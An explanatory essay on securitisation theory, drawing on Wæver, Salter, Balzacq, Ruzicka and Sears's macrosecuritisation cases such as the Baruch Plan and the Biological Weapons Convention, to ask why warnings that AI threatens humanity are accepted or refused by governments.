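# Treating AI risk as a security issue: why warnings are accepted or refused, and what advocates do next

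## What it means to treat a danger as a security issue

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why governments answer some dangers with emergency powers and leave others to ordinary debate. Since the mid-2010s a growing number of researchers, company leaders and campaigners have warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Some want measures that governments would hardly consider for an ordinary technology, such as an international halt to development. Their chances of getting such measures depend partly on whether their audience accepts that AI threatens human survival.

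Ole Wæver, then at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, introduced the idea in a 1989 working paper. He, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. In *Securitization Theory* (2011), Balzacq traces the word "securitisation" to banking, where it has the unrelated meaning of turning loans into assets that investors can trade.

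The theory grew out of a dispute at the end of the Cold War. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes one camp that wanted security studies to keep its focus on military force and another that wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver sympathised with the second camp but worried that the list would grow until it covered all of politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the 1998 book kept the old link between security and survival, and examined how an issue in any of five sectors (military, political, economic, societal or environmental) comes to be seen as a matter of life and death.

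### The parts of a securitising move

A securitising move is an attempt to get an issue accepted as a threat to survival, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A speech act, a concept from the philosopher J. L. Austin, is an utterance that does something instead of describing something, such as making a bet, naming a ship or saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver argued that calling a development a security matter is a speech act, because the official who does so claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

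The **securitising actor** is the person or body that makes the move. In his early writing, Wæver reserved this role for elites, above all state leaders. The 1998 book also lists lobbyists and pressure groups, which matters for AI because many people who warn about it hold no public office.

The **threat** is whatever the actor says will do the harm. It has to be existential, meaning it endangers survival and not only comfort or wealth.

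The **referent object** is what the actor says is under threat. It is often a nation, but it can also be a culture, an economy or the human species. Two people who both worry about AI can disagree about what it threatens. Someone who says a rival's lead in AI endangers the country will probably want to speed up development, while someone who says AI itself endangers everyone will probably want to stop it.

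The **audience** is whoever must accept the move for it to succeed, such as a president, a legislature, officials or voters. Mark Salter, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of Balzacq's collection, argues that elite, technocratic, scientific and popular settings each have their own standard of persuasion. If the audience refuses, the claim remains only a securitising move, according to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*.

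**Extraordinary measures** are actions beyond the ordinary rules of politics that the actor justifies by pointing to the threat. Examples include detention without trial and the stay-at-home orders of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Copenhagen School distrusts such measures because they leave less room for disagreement. Its members generally prefer desecuritisation, which means moving an issue out of security and back into normal politics. "Success" in this theory means only that an audience accepted a claim, and does not imply approval.

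A case from Kyrgyzstan shows how the parts fit together. In October 2005 prisoners shot a member of parliament, Tynychbek Akmatbaev, while he was visiting a prison colony near the capital, Bishkek. His brother, who many people thought ran a criminal group, then led hundreds of protesters into the city to demand the prime minister's resignation. On 29 October civil society groups held their own demonstration. They claimed that criminals were taking over the government and that the country might not survive it, and they called for order. In her chapter of Balzacq's book, Claire Wilkinson, who was in Bishkek at the time, treats the organisers as the securitising actor and the citizens who came as the audience. Most of the audience already agreed before anyone made a speech, after more than a week of reading frightening newspapers and watching a president who seemed to do nothing.

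### The power plant and the missile

An example from the debate over AI policy shows how much depends on whether people accept a danger as a security issue. Suppose country A builds a coal-fired power plant near its border with country B, and the pollution kills an average of ten of B's citizens a year. If B bombed the plant, almost everyone would think its government had gone mad. But if A fired a missile across the border and killed five people, B's cabinet would seriously discuss bombing the launch site.

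The missile kills half as many people as one year of smoke, and the plant will go on running, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference. The difference depends on what B's government can claim and expect people to believe. B's citizens and allies already understand a missile as an attack by a foreign state, which the armed forces must answer. They see pollution differently because the ten victims are a statistical estimate, nobody in A set out to kill them, and B has familiar remedies in diplomacy, compensation and emission limits. A minister who called the plant an act of war would be making a securitising move, and it would almost certainly fail.

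One can fairly object that the two events differ in substance, whatever anyone says about them. A missile shows hostile intent, more may follow, and a government that ignores the first may invite the second. The features of a danger make some claims easier to accept than others, and the example does not prove that people can turn anything into a security issue.

But those features leave much unexplained. Salter observes that heart disease, diabetes and road accidents kill far more Americans than the attacks of 11 September 2001 did, yet nobody can successfully present them as security issues. *Emergency measures*, an article comparing terrorism with climate change, reports that political leaders were willing to treat terrorism, but not climate change, as an urgent threat that needed emergency measures. It acknowledges that some characteristics of climate change worked against securitisation,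 but attributes much of the difference to the leaders' own beliefs.

### Claims on behalf of more than one state

Most early work on securitisation dealt with claims like Country B's, that a state must defend itself against a neighbour. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, gave two reasons for this. States and similar groups find it easy to cast one another as threats, and a speaker who wants to protect individuals, or the international system as a whole, has trouble finding an audience. They still thought the theory had paid too little attention to what happens above the level of states, and they proposed the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilisation, a cause like "the free world", or all of humanity.

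Humanity securitisation presents humanity as what governments must protect, usually through joint restraint, while national securitisation presents the nation that way, usually against a rival state. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a call for the free world to build powerful AI before China does is made on behalf of more than one country, but it leads to measures typical of national rivalry, such as secrecy and faster development.

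It is also unclear who should receive a claim made on behalf of humanity, since no world government exists to accept it. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar whose dissertation abstract appears in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, concluded that the great powers decide whether such claims are accepted, and each has its own security to consider.

### Threat, risk and normal politics

A speaker can warn of serious harm without claiming that survival is at stake right now. By the early 2010s some writers regarded risk as the new form of security, in which exceptional measures became permanent and governments used them against dangers that were merely possible. Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), thought securitisation theory needed a separate category for risk. For him, a threat directly causes harm, whereas a risk is a condition that makes harm possible. Gaan,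 who applies the distinction to climate change, describes the response to risk as long-term precaution. Risk-based securitisation, or riskification, treats an issue as a lasting source of possible harm, while threat-based securitisation treats it as an immediate danger to survival.

In normal politics, B's government treats the smoke from the power plant as one problem among many. It weighs the deaths against the price of electricity and its relations with A, settles for better filters and some compensation, and leaves the next government free to reopen the matter.

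If B's officials use risk-based securitisation, they present pollution from across the border as a danger the country will have to guard against indefinitely. They can then justify permanent air monitoring, wide safety margins and regular inspections, perhaps before anyone has proved that the plant caused a particular death. They cannot justify bombing the plant, because they do not claim that it is about to destroy B.

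In threat-based securitisation, officials say that the plant will destroy the nation unless someone stops it soon. If the audience believes them, the price of electricity no longer matters much, and people may consider using force.

Proposals for governing AI divide in a similar way. Governments can adopt technical standards, pre-release testing of models, and rules on who pays for damage through normal politics or as precautions, without claiming that survival is at stake. An international moratorium on advanced AI, or a state-run crash programme to build it first, would override many commercial and military interests. A government seems unlikely to choose either unless it has accepted some claim of threat.

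The choice between threat and risk is separate from the choice of referent object. *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, a comparison of Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States, classifies climate arguments by whether they concern a territory, individuals or the planet, and by whether they follow a logic of security or of risk. A warning can therefore concern all of humanity and still lead to nothing stronger than precaution. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an article from 2012, describes this outcome in climate politics, where speakers use the language of apocalypse and governments respond with piecemeal, technocratic risk management. The article attributes the mismatch to a style of politics that combines the two logics. Alarming language is therefore weak evidence that an audience has accepted a threat, and the measures the audience adopts are better evidence.

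### A scale of success

Scholars disagree about whether anyone has securitised climate change. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* calls the climate debate a prominent example of securitisation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, write that every attempt to macrosecuritise climate change or nuclear weapons has failed so far. Both describe much the same history, and much of their disagreement comes from what they count as success.

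The 1998 book did not settle what counts as a successful move. Salter quotes a passage from it that does not require an actual emergency measure, only that the argument resonate enough to make such a measure legitimate. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, reads the same theory as counting a move successful only when extraordinary measures follow. She also argues that a theory that takes security to be whatever people make of it should let practitioners judge success, but this one leaves the judgement to scholars.

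Salter prefers to think of success as a threshold that a move approaches by several routes. He puts four questions to any securitising move, and Sears's work supplies a fifth. In plain words they are:

1. How far do people discuss the issue as part of a wider political debate?
2. Does the audience accept that the threat is existential?
3. Does the audience accept the proposed remedy?
4. Does the securitising actor gain new or emergency powers?
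5. Is the response sufficient to reduce or remove the danger?

The first question comes first because an issue has to enter politics before anyone can move it beyond the normal political rules. The second and third often get different answers. After September 2001, most Americans accepted that al-Qaeda posed an existential threat and that the government had an emergency role in airports. Travellers, airlines and civil libertarians still disputed the screening rules, and a significant part of the public rejected the invasion of Iraq as an answer to al-Qaeda.

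Salter is stricter than the Copenhagen School on the fourth question. He requires a change in official discourse, a budget or policy, because "resonance" is too unstable to measure and invites speculation about what a government might have done. His cases are American counter-terrorism programmes, in which the government asked for powers it would use itself. Researchers who warn about AI usually ask for powers that a regulator or an international body would hold. For AI, the fourth question therefore has to cover new powers for whoever would carry out the remedy.

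All these answers can vary with the audience. Voters may accept that a threat is existential while the officials who would have to act on it do not, or the other way round.

The fifth question differs from the first four because answering it requires some knowledge of the danger itself. Sears used the term macrosecuritisation failure for cases where a credible warning of a threat to humanity does not lead states to act sufficiently. Suppose a government decides that AI will determine the nation's survival, takes control of the leading laboratories and funds them heavily. The answer to each of the first four questions is yes, but humanity may be in more danger than before. The opposite could also happen, if routine regulation proved sufficient without any emergency. Analysts who include sufficiency in their definition of success miss both possibilities, so it is better to score acceptance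 and sufficiency separately.

### Whether the danger is real

Securitisation theory allows for real threats, even though Balzacq writes that no issue is essentially a menace. Baele and Thomson explain that the theory's users study why people perceive an issue as a threat and leave aside whether it objectively is one. Other scholars who work with the theory do speak of real threats. Rita Floyd, quoted in an essay on climate policy at E-International Relations, defines an objective existential threat as one that endangers survival "regardless of whether anyone has realized this". *Symposium introduction*, which discusses a theory of when securitisation is morally just, says that securitising a real threat remains a political choice. Under that theory, leaders who face a real threat and meet the other conditions are permitted to securitise it but have no duty to do so.

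An audience can accept a false warning or reject a true one. As Salter recounts, the Bush administration convinced Congress that Iraq was an existential threat, but the intelligence assessments of the time were wrong about a stockpile of chemical weapons. When a president or a legislature rejects a warning about AI, the refusal is evidence about the audience, the speaker and the form of the claim, but people have to study AI to settle how dangerous it is.

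## Theories of why security claims are accepted or refused

According to the Copenhagen School, certain facilitating conditions make an audience more likely to accept a security claim. These concern the form of the claim, the position of the speaker, and the history that people associate with the threat. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, takes this list from Wæver and the 1998 book.

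The form of a security claim matters because Wæver treats the claim as a speech act, which, like a wedding vow, only works if people follow the procedure. A securitising actor has to claim an existential threat and call for extraordinary measures. A scientist who tells a committee that a technology "raises concerns" has not made a security claim that the committee could accept or refuse. Balzacq adds that the actor must convey how little time is left before something irreversible happens. People rarely grant emergency powers against a danger they think can wait.

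A speaker who warns of a threat needs some authority in the eyes of the audience, though not necessarily an official post. People also accept a threat more easily when they already associate that kind of threat with danger. A minister who warns about a missile has little to explain, because citizens know what missiles do. Someone who warns that AI could wipe out humanity has a harder job, because nothing like it has ever happened.

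These conditions only make a security claim more or less likely to be accepted. Wæver insisted that they can never replace the political act, so a claim that meets all of them can still fail. McDonald complains that the Copenhagen School mentions the historical condition but hardly uses it, because the theory concentrates on the moment of speech.

### A trawler in the Barents Sea

In *When Security Speech Acts Misfire*, Åtland and Ven Bruusgaard applied this framework to a security claim that failed. In October 2005, Norwegian coast guard inspectors boarded the Russian trawler Elektron near Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago under Norwegian sovereignty, and found what they took to be conclusive evidence of illegal fishing. Norway has regulated fishing within 200 miles of Svalbard since 1977, but Russia disputes its right to. The coast guard ordered the trawler to Tromsø, Norway. On 16 October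 the captain headed for Russia instead, with two inspectors still on board, and four coast guard ships chased him.

Several Russians tried to make the chase a matter of national security. The head of a fishing industry union in Murmansk said the navy ought to protect its members' boats. The head of the federal fisheries directorate called Norway's conduct "terrorism and aggression", and the ultranationalist party leader Vladimir Zhirinovsky proposed war games in the Barents Sea. Russia's leaders did not escalate. Åtland and Ven Bruusgaard concluded that this was mainly because the speakers lacked social capital, the standing and connections that would have made decision-makers listen.

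An earlier incident weakens this explanation. In April 2001 Norway arrested another Russian trawler, the Chernigov, in the same waters. The chairman of Russia's fisheries committee threatened that the navy would sink Norwegian coast guard vessels if they did it again, and a few months later the Northern Fleet sent a destroyer to the zone for ten days. The chairman held much the same kind of post as the official whose words had no effect in 2005, so job titles alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps he had better connections, or perhaps the government's priorities had changed by the time of the Elektron.

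### Audiences and their surroundings

Balzacq thinks the comparison with marriage is misleading, because a securitising actor has to persuade people, while nobody at a wedding has to persuade the registrar. The actor may use metaphors, stereotypes, emotions, gestures, silence and even lies. In his account, the result depends on what the audience already feels, the circumstances, and the power of both speaker and listener. He also wants researchers to find out who the audience is in each case, rather than take it as given, as the older version of the theory did.

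He also argues that an issue can become a security problem with little or no speech, through the routine work of officials. In an example McDonald takes from the French scholar Didier Bigo, governments handed immigration to the police and the military, and over many years people came to see immigrants as a threat, without any dramatic announcement.

A case from Australia supports the emphasis on audience and context. In August 2001 the government used the navy to block the Tampa, a cargo ship that had rescued more than 400 asylum seekers. Ministers said that people arriving by boat undermined Australian sovereignty, and most of the population supported the government. McDonald points out that what looks like a textbook success within a few weeks had been building since at least the mid-1990s, when the nationalist politician Pauline Hanson campaigned against immigration and the government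 set up detention centres.

Kevin Rudd's government later tried to widen the list of security threats to include climate change. The Conversation's *Rudd and the failed promise of climate security* compares its claims with the earlier government's claims about asylum seekers, and McDonald called the climate case a failed securitisation in a 2012 article. Both governments had the authority of office, so the speaker's rank cannot explain why only one claim worked. Opponents of the climate claim made a strong competing claim that cutting emissions would threaten Australians' wealth and economic growth, and even people who wanted strong action had to argue in those terms.

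*The Securitisation of Climate Change in the Australian political-military sector*, a thesis that analysed more than 3,500 statements and policies, found that the Australian Defence Force did not present climate change as a security issue and adopted only a minimal strategy, unlike the US military. The thesis links this to how politicised the subject had become in Australia. The comparison shows at least that armed forces do not always ignore climate change.

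### Four settings, four standards

All four of Salter's settings appear in his account of American counter-terrorism, and each has its own standard of persuasion. The elite setting includes people like the defence secretary, the technocratic setting includes the agencies that run programmes, and the scientific setting includes expert reviewers. The popular setting is the public and the press.

Salter's main case is Total Information Awareness, a programme to search government and commercial records for signs of terrorism. A newspaper columnist warned that it would cover credit card purchases, prescriptions, emails and bridge tolls. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding it in January 2002 under John Poindexter, known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the project after discussing it with Poindexter over lunch, despite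 the reservations of scientists and civil libertarians on a review committee. Library, privacy and libertarian groups then campaigned publicly against it, and the Senate stopped its funding in July 2003. In Salter's reading, the opponents accepted terrorism as an existential threat but rejected the remedy.

The Policy Analysis Market collapsed even faster. It was a DARPA project in which experts would bet on political and economic events in the Middle East, and the prices were supposed to combine what they knew. To win funding, its designers had used dramatic examples of possible bets, including one on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. When two senators publicised the project in July 2003, newspapers called it grotesque, and the Pentagon cancelled it within about a day. The economists defended it as a value-free way of gathering information, but the public's main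 objection to them was this same argument, which had earlier persuaded DARPA.

Salter also thinks that in every society, leaders and voters can deal with only so many emergencies and budgets can cover only so many, so a new claim competes with all the others. Even after a claim succeeds, the issue tends to return to ordinary politics unless someone keeps working to have it treated as a security issue.

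### A mechanism instead of a law

Guzzini argues in *Securitization as a causal mechanism* that the theory can explain outcomes even though so much depends on circumstances. He treats securitisation as a mechanism, meaning a process that can produce a result in the right surroundings, as a match lights in dry air but not in rain. A mechanism is more than a description of what happened but less than a general law. A law such as "whenever a president announces a threat to survival, the legislature grants new powers" would have too many exceptions.

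Guzzini thinks the success of a security claim depends on a country's existing debates about foreign policy, its memories of past lessons, its favourite metaphors and the groups whose recognition matters to its identity. Authority also matters, but he does not think it alone determines success. For example, two governments might hear the same warning about a foreign weapons programme. A country that remembers appeasing a dictator will probably act on the warning, while one that remembers invading a country over weapons that turned out not to exist will ask for proof.

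This is plausible, but an analyst who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a memory that fits it. So Guzzini's account can support predictions only if someone names the relevant memories before the decision. A post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, makes the broader complaint that securitisation describes a process but falls well short of a fully specified causal theory.

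### The missing failures

Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, argues that scholars cannot know what makes securitisation succeed because they have studied successful cases almost exclusively. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) encouraged this by stating that security analysis is mainly interested in successes. Ruzicka suspects that many securitising moves fail, perhaps most, but nobody has the data to confirm this.

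A researcher who counts only successful moves cannot tell whether high office makes success more likely. Suppose a sample of 20 successful moves includes 18 by heads of government and two by campaign groups. If heads of government made 180 moves in total and campaign groups made 20, both groups succeeded 10 percent of the time. High office made no difference to the success rate, and leaders dominated the sample only because they made most of the moves.

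Ruzicka adds that scholars who expect talk of security to be powerful may notice it more when it works. Psychologists call this the frequency illusion. People overestimate how often they come across things that are memorable or that they have just learned about, which could have led scholars to exaggerate how much power elites gain by invoking security.

He offers several cases that the emphasis on social capital cannot easily explain. In October 2016 a decrepit Russian fleet sailed down the English Channel, and the alarm in Britain led to very little despite heavy press coverage. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but this did not become a security crisis, though one might have expected it to. As president, Barack Obama called for abolishing nuclear weapons because they threaten life on the planet, and then oversaw a massive upgrade of the American arsenal.

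These cases are suggestive, but Ruzicka gives each only a sentence or two. He does not show that anyone asked for emergency measures over the Russian ships or the embassy. Obama's case is the strongest because the speaker and the claim are both clear. But Obama also ran the government that ignored his warning, so it is hard to describe this as an audience rejecting a speaker.

Ruzicka lists four reasons why a move might fail, and accepts that there are others:

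- The speaker does not know how to talk about security in that setting. An accusation of witchcraft would go down differently in Salem today than it did in the 1690s.
- The speaker lacks authority with the audience, as Åtland and Ven Bruusgaard concluded about the Elektron.
- The threat itself does not lend itself to securitisation. Ruzicka puts nuclear weapons here, since governments also regard them as a source of security.
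- The audience refuses. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, many Liberians distrusted their government so much that they thought its warnings were lies.

A few more studies of failure will not fix the problem by themselves, because Åtland and Ven Bruusgaard also chose their case by its outcome. Researchers would need a list of moves compiled without regard to how they ended, and would need to examine every move in the same way. Stritzel (2007) quotes Wæver's admission that empirical studies of securitisation follow no standard format, so even the existing cases are difficult to compare. Such a list would also leave out people who are too frightened to speak. Lene Hansen made this point about women at risk of honour killing in Pakistan, who could put themselves in more danger by describing the threat.

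Selection bias is less of a problem for claims about how a single case worked. If cabinet minutes show that ministers changed their minds after a briefing, the briefing probably mattered, even if many other briefings failed. Guzzini's approach is therefore still useful for reconstructing a single decision, although advocates cannot use it to learn which tactics usually work.

Ruzicka also asks whether a failed move can pave the way for a later success, and leaves the question open. The Tampa case shows how this might happen, since years of hostile rhetoric came before the blockade, but the order of events is weak evidence that one led to the other. Stronger evidence would be that the people who made the later decision had taken arguments, contacts or draft laws from the earlier campaign. A researcher would also need to ask whether a new event, such as an attack or an accident, would have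 persuaded them anyway.

### Whether "the audience refused" explains anything

Saying that a warning failed because its audience did not accept it is circular if the only evidence that the audience refused it is that the government did nothing.

McDonald notes that the Copenhagen School never properly explains what it means for an audience to back a claim, or how anyone would know that it had. His example is Tony Blair's warnings about Iraqi weapons. Depending on how one reads the theory, the securitisation happened when Blair spoke, when Parliament voted or when the troops went in. The same objection could be made to much of the literature.

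Without a clear test, scholars can also count the same case as both a success and a failure. Salter calls the REAL ID Act, which set national standards for American driving licences, a failure in one passage because the public and the states did not believe that identity fraud threatened the nation's survival, but a success in another because the measure became law and met little public resistance. Scholars can also disagree with each other. Maria Julia Trombetta, who also contributed to Balzacq's collection, counts as successes some environmental appeals that the Copenhagen School dismissed as failures, because they led to policies that governments would probably not have adopted otherwise.

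An analyst can also explain any result by deciding afterwards which audience mattered. Rumsfeld supported Total Information Awareness but the Senate rejected it, so the analyst could count the case as either an acceptance or a refusal.

Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the audience in advance and looking for evidence of acceptance that is separate from the measure itself. This could be a survey of voters from before the decision, what legislators say in hearings and private letters when no bill is at stake, or officials' internal memos and requests for staff and money. A survey from before the warning is also valuable, because an audience may already agree, as most of the protesters in Bishkek did, in which case the speaker has not persuaded anyone.

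Researchers can also study refusals by searching speeches and records for the arguments Ruzicka expects opponents to make: that the matter is not a security issue, that the real security issue is something else, or that other threats have to come first. Some of the best evidence may stay hidden for years, though. Åtland and Ven Bruusgaard could not establish what Russian and Norwegian officials told each other during the chase, because the records were classified.

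Acceptance and action do not always go together, so acceptance needs separate evidence. Salter cites a 2004 poll in which only 5 percent of Americans found physical torture acceptable, at a time when parts of the military and the bureaucracy accepted its use in interrogations. Opponents of Total Information Awareness, meanwhile, believed in the threat. A proposal can therefore fail even when its audience accepts the threat, so non-acceptance explains a failure only when there is evidence of it.

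### What the theories imply for AI

These scholars were writing about trawlers, terrorists and asylum seekers, so the predictions below are inferences from their work.

| Account | Who should persuade whom, and with what claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The original facilitating conditions | A recognised authority should tell those in power that AI endangers survival and that ordinary regulation cannot prevent it, and should connect AI to dangers they already fear | Audiences accept hedged warnings from unknown speakers as often as full claims from recognised ones |
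| Åtland and Ven Bruusgaard | People whom decision-makers already trust should take the warning to them, because leaders will ignore outsiders | Trusted insiders fail as often as outsiders do |
| Balzacq | Advocates should work out whose consent they need and build on what those people already believe, when events are favourable | Audiences with very different beliefs and circumstances react to the same warning in the same way |
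| Salter | Advocates should make a different case in each setting, such as technical evidence for scientists, workable procedures for officials and shared values for voters | One argument does equally well everywhere, or success in one setting reliably carries over to the others |
| Guzzini | People with authority in foreign policy should connect AI to lessons that their own country remembers | Countries with very different memories respond alike, or the speaker's rank alone predicts the result |

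Ruzicka's argument implies that any test of these theories should count the warnings nobody acted on as well as the famous ones.

One way to test these accounts would be to compare responses when a prominent scientist gives the same warning in several countries. The scientist's standing and the form of the claim would stay roughly the same, so the original conditions and the social capital explanation give little reason to expect very different results. If some governments accepted the warning and others dismissed it, Balzacq and Guzzini would have the better explanation. If scientists in every country accepted it but defence officials in none of them did, the evidence would favour Salter. If governments became more receptive after a serious AI accident, that would not help to choose between the accounts, because it would fit nearly all of them.

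All five accounts mostly treat a refusal as a failure of persuasion. But a government could fully believe a warning about AI and still reject a halt to development because it expects a rival to continue. In that case, a better speaker or argument would not change its decision.

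## How states answered earlier warnings of danger to all humanity

In the dissertation he finished shortly before his death in March 2023, Nathan Sears examined why states do so little about dangers that could end civilisation or kill everyone. He concluded that warnings fail when rival governments fear each other more than they fear the danger they share.

### Why the great powers decide

In Sears's theory, the great powers decide what happens to such warnings because there is no world government to do so. His unusual test for a great power was whether it could destroy humanity. In a 2021 paper, he compared eight states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only the United States, Russia and China met the standard. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher who knew him, explains that these are also the states that contribute to the danger. The governments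 that would have to agree on a remedy therefore have the most to give up.

Inside each great power, humanity securitisation (treating a danger as a threat to all humanity) competes with national securitisation (treating it as a threat to the nation). A government can hardly pursue both, because it cannot hand its bomb factories to an international body while trying to build bombs faster than its rival.

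Sears named three variables that tip the balance:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** If the ranking of states is changing, a new weapon could decide who ends up on top, and restraint looks riskier.
- **The power and interests of domestic actors.** Armed forces, laboratories, companies and scientists all try to persuade the state, and some of them have much better access than others.
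- **The beliefs of political leaders.** A president may see the technology as the main threat, or may see a foreign government that way.

When these conditions favour national securitisation, each great power looks after its own strength and the warning fails. Agreement becomes possible, but not guaranteed, when they favour humanity securitisation.

Sears counted an ignored warning as a macrosecuritisation failure only if the speaker had a reasonable claim to be heard and offered hope of survival through extraordinary action.

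He thought successful macrosecuritisation was worth having. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, remark on his largely positive view of security, which sets him apart from the Copenhagen School and its distrust of emergency powers. He did have some doubts, and Belfield quotes him asking who defines "humanity" and for what ends. Belfield also recalls that colleagues at Cambridge argued with him over whether such a powerful political move might justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

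### International control of atomic energy

The first of Sears's three detailed cases runs from 1942, when the US Army took charge of the effort to build an atomic bomb, to the end of 1946.

Some scientists saw early on that the atomic bomb would still be a problem after the war. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project before anyone used the weapon. He hoped this would lead to an agreement on joint controls. They turned him down that September and agreed to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and spoil the chances of international control. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later.

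Governments then took up the idea of international control of atomic energy. Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, proposed in September 1945 that the United States approach Moscow directly about controls on the atomic bomb. In November the American, British and Canadian leaders called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set one up in January 1946 in its first resolution.

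In March 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote a plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants everywhere. They did not think inspectors alone could police national atomic industries, because much of the equipment used for power stations can also be used to make bombs. Under the plan, if a government seized a plant on its territory, the rest of the world would know at once and have time to respond.

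President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal based on this plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Lewis-Jones begins *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* with this speech and argues that thinking about national security obscures the security of humanity.

The Baruch Plan kept the international authority but added that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, then settle the controls, and that the veto stay.

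Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy the only atomic bombs in the world before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories, which were working on a bomb. In July, during the talks, the US military tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

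All three of Sears's variables pointed towards national securitisation. Germany and Japan had just collapsed, and the two strongest remaining powers faced each other across Europe. At home, the army and the project's managers controlled the information, while the scientists who wanted international control lost much of their access when the war ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to catch up, which made a monopoly look worth keeping. As for the leaders, Rendall (2026) judges in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

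But Baruch's speech is a problem for a theory about competing narratives. He was the official delegate of a great power, and he spoke on behalf of humanity in almost the strongest language available. His terms still protected the American lead. The order in which a government will make concessions is therefore a better guide to which kind of securitisation has won than the language it uses.

It is also hard to tell how much of the failure came from disbelief in the warning and how much from distrust. Stalin's lack of interest suggests that he never accepted it. But two leaders who fully believed the warning could still have quarrelled over who should disarm first.

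### The ban on biological weapons

Sears's second detailed case, the Biological Weapons Convention, ended in agreement. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, on which a deal looked far away. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty for both. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks, saying that mankind already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and the convention, the first treaty to outlaw possession of an entire class of weapons, opened for signature in April 1972.

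Conditions were better than in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals, but each now had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against any attack, so neither could expect to gain a decisive advantage from anthrax. The American armed forces were not strongly attached to weapons that work slowly and depend on the wind.

A president who cared only about American power could also have renounced biological weapons, as Nixon did. American officials doubted that the weapons would be much use in war, and they worried that poorer countries could make them cheaply. Nixon's language about mankind fits humanity securitisation, but the case cannot show that concern for humanity led to his decision.

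The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the suspect may hold a veto there. Baruch had refused to accept that arrangement for atomic energy. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued. Belfield doubts that Sears should have counted the convention as a success, because the Soviet programme became the largest in history and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons.

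His doubt is reasonable, but it concerns only part of what "success" covers. The United States accepted the remedy and carried it out, while the Soviet Union accepted it only formally. Judged by whether the response was sufficient, the convention did badly for at least its first 20 years, and that counts against it under Sears's own definition.

### Ten warnings and what they asked for

Sears looked at ten warnings in all, most of them more briefly. The table gives his verdicts. The column on what the remedy would have required of the great powers is not part of his classification.

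| Warning | Sears's verdict | What the great powers would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Bombs or bomb projects, and control of their own atomic industries |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partial success | Very little, since they kept their own weapons |
| Biological weapons | At least partial success | Weapons that American officials thought of limited use |
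| Ozone hole | At least partial success | A group of industrial gases that companies could replace |
| Nuclear winter | At least partial success | Some warheads, but not deterrence |
| Global warming | Failure | Cheap fossil fuels |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | Their whole arsenals |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | A possible lead in a technology with military and commercial value |
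| Climate emergency | Failure | Fossil fuels, and much faster |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Some uses of land, forests and seas |

The great powers accepted remedies that required them to give up little and refused those that required them to give up a lot. This fits Sears's theory, since governments will protect whatever they think their national strength depends on. It fits equally well with a simpler account in which governments weigh what they would gain and lose, and stories about humanity and the nation make little difference.

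Optimists tend to cite the ozone case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut production of the gases. Later amendments turned the cuts into an almost complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

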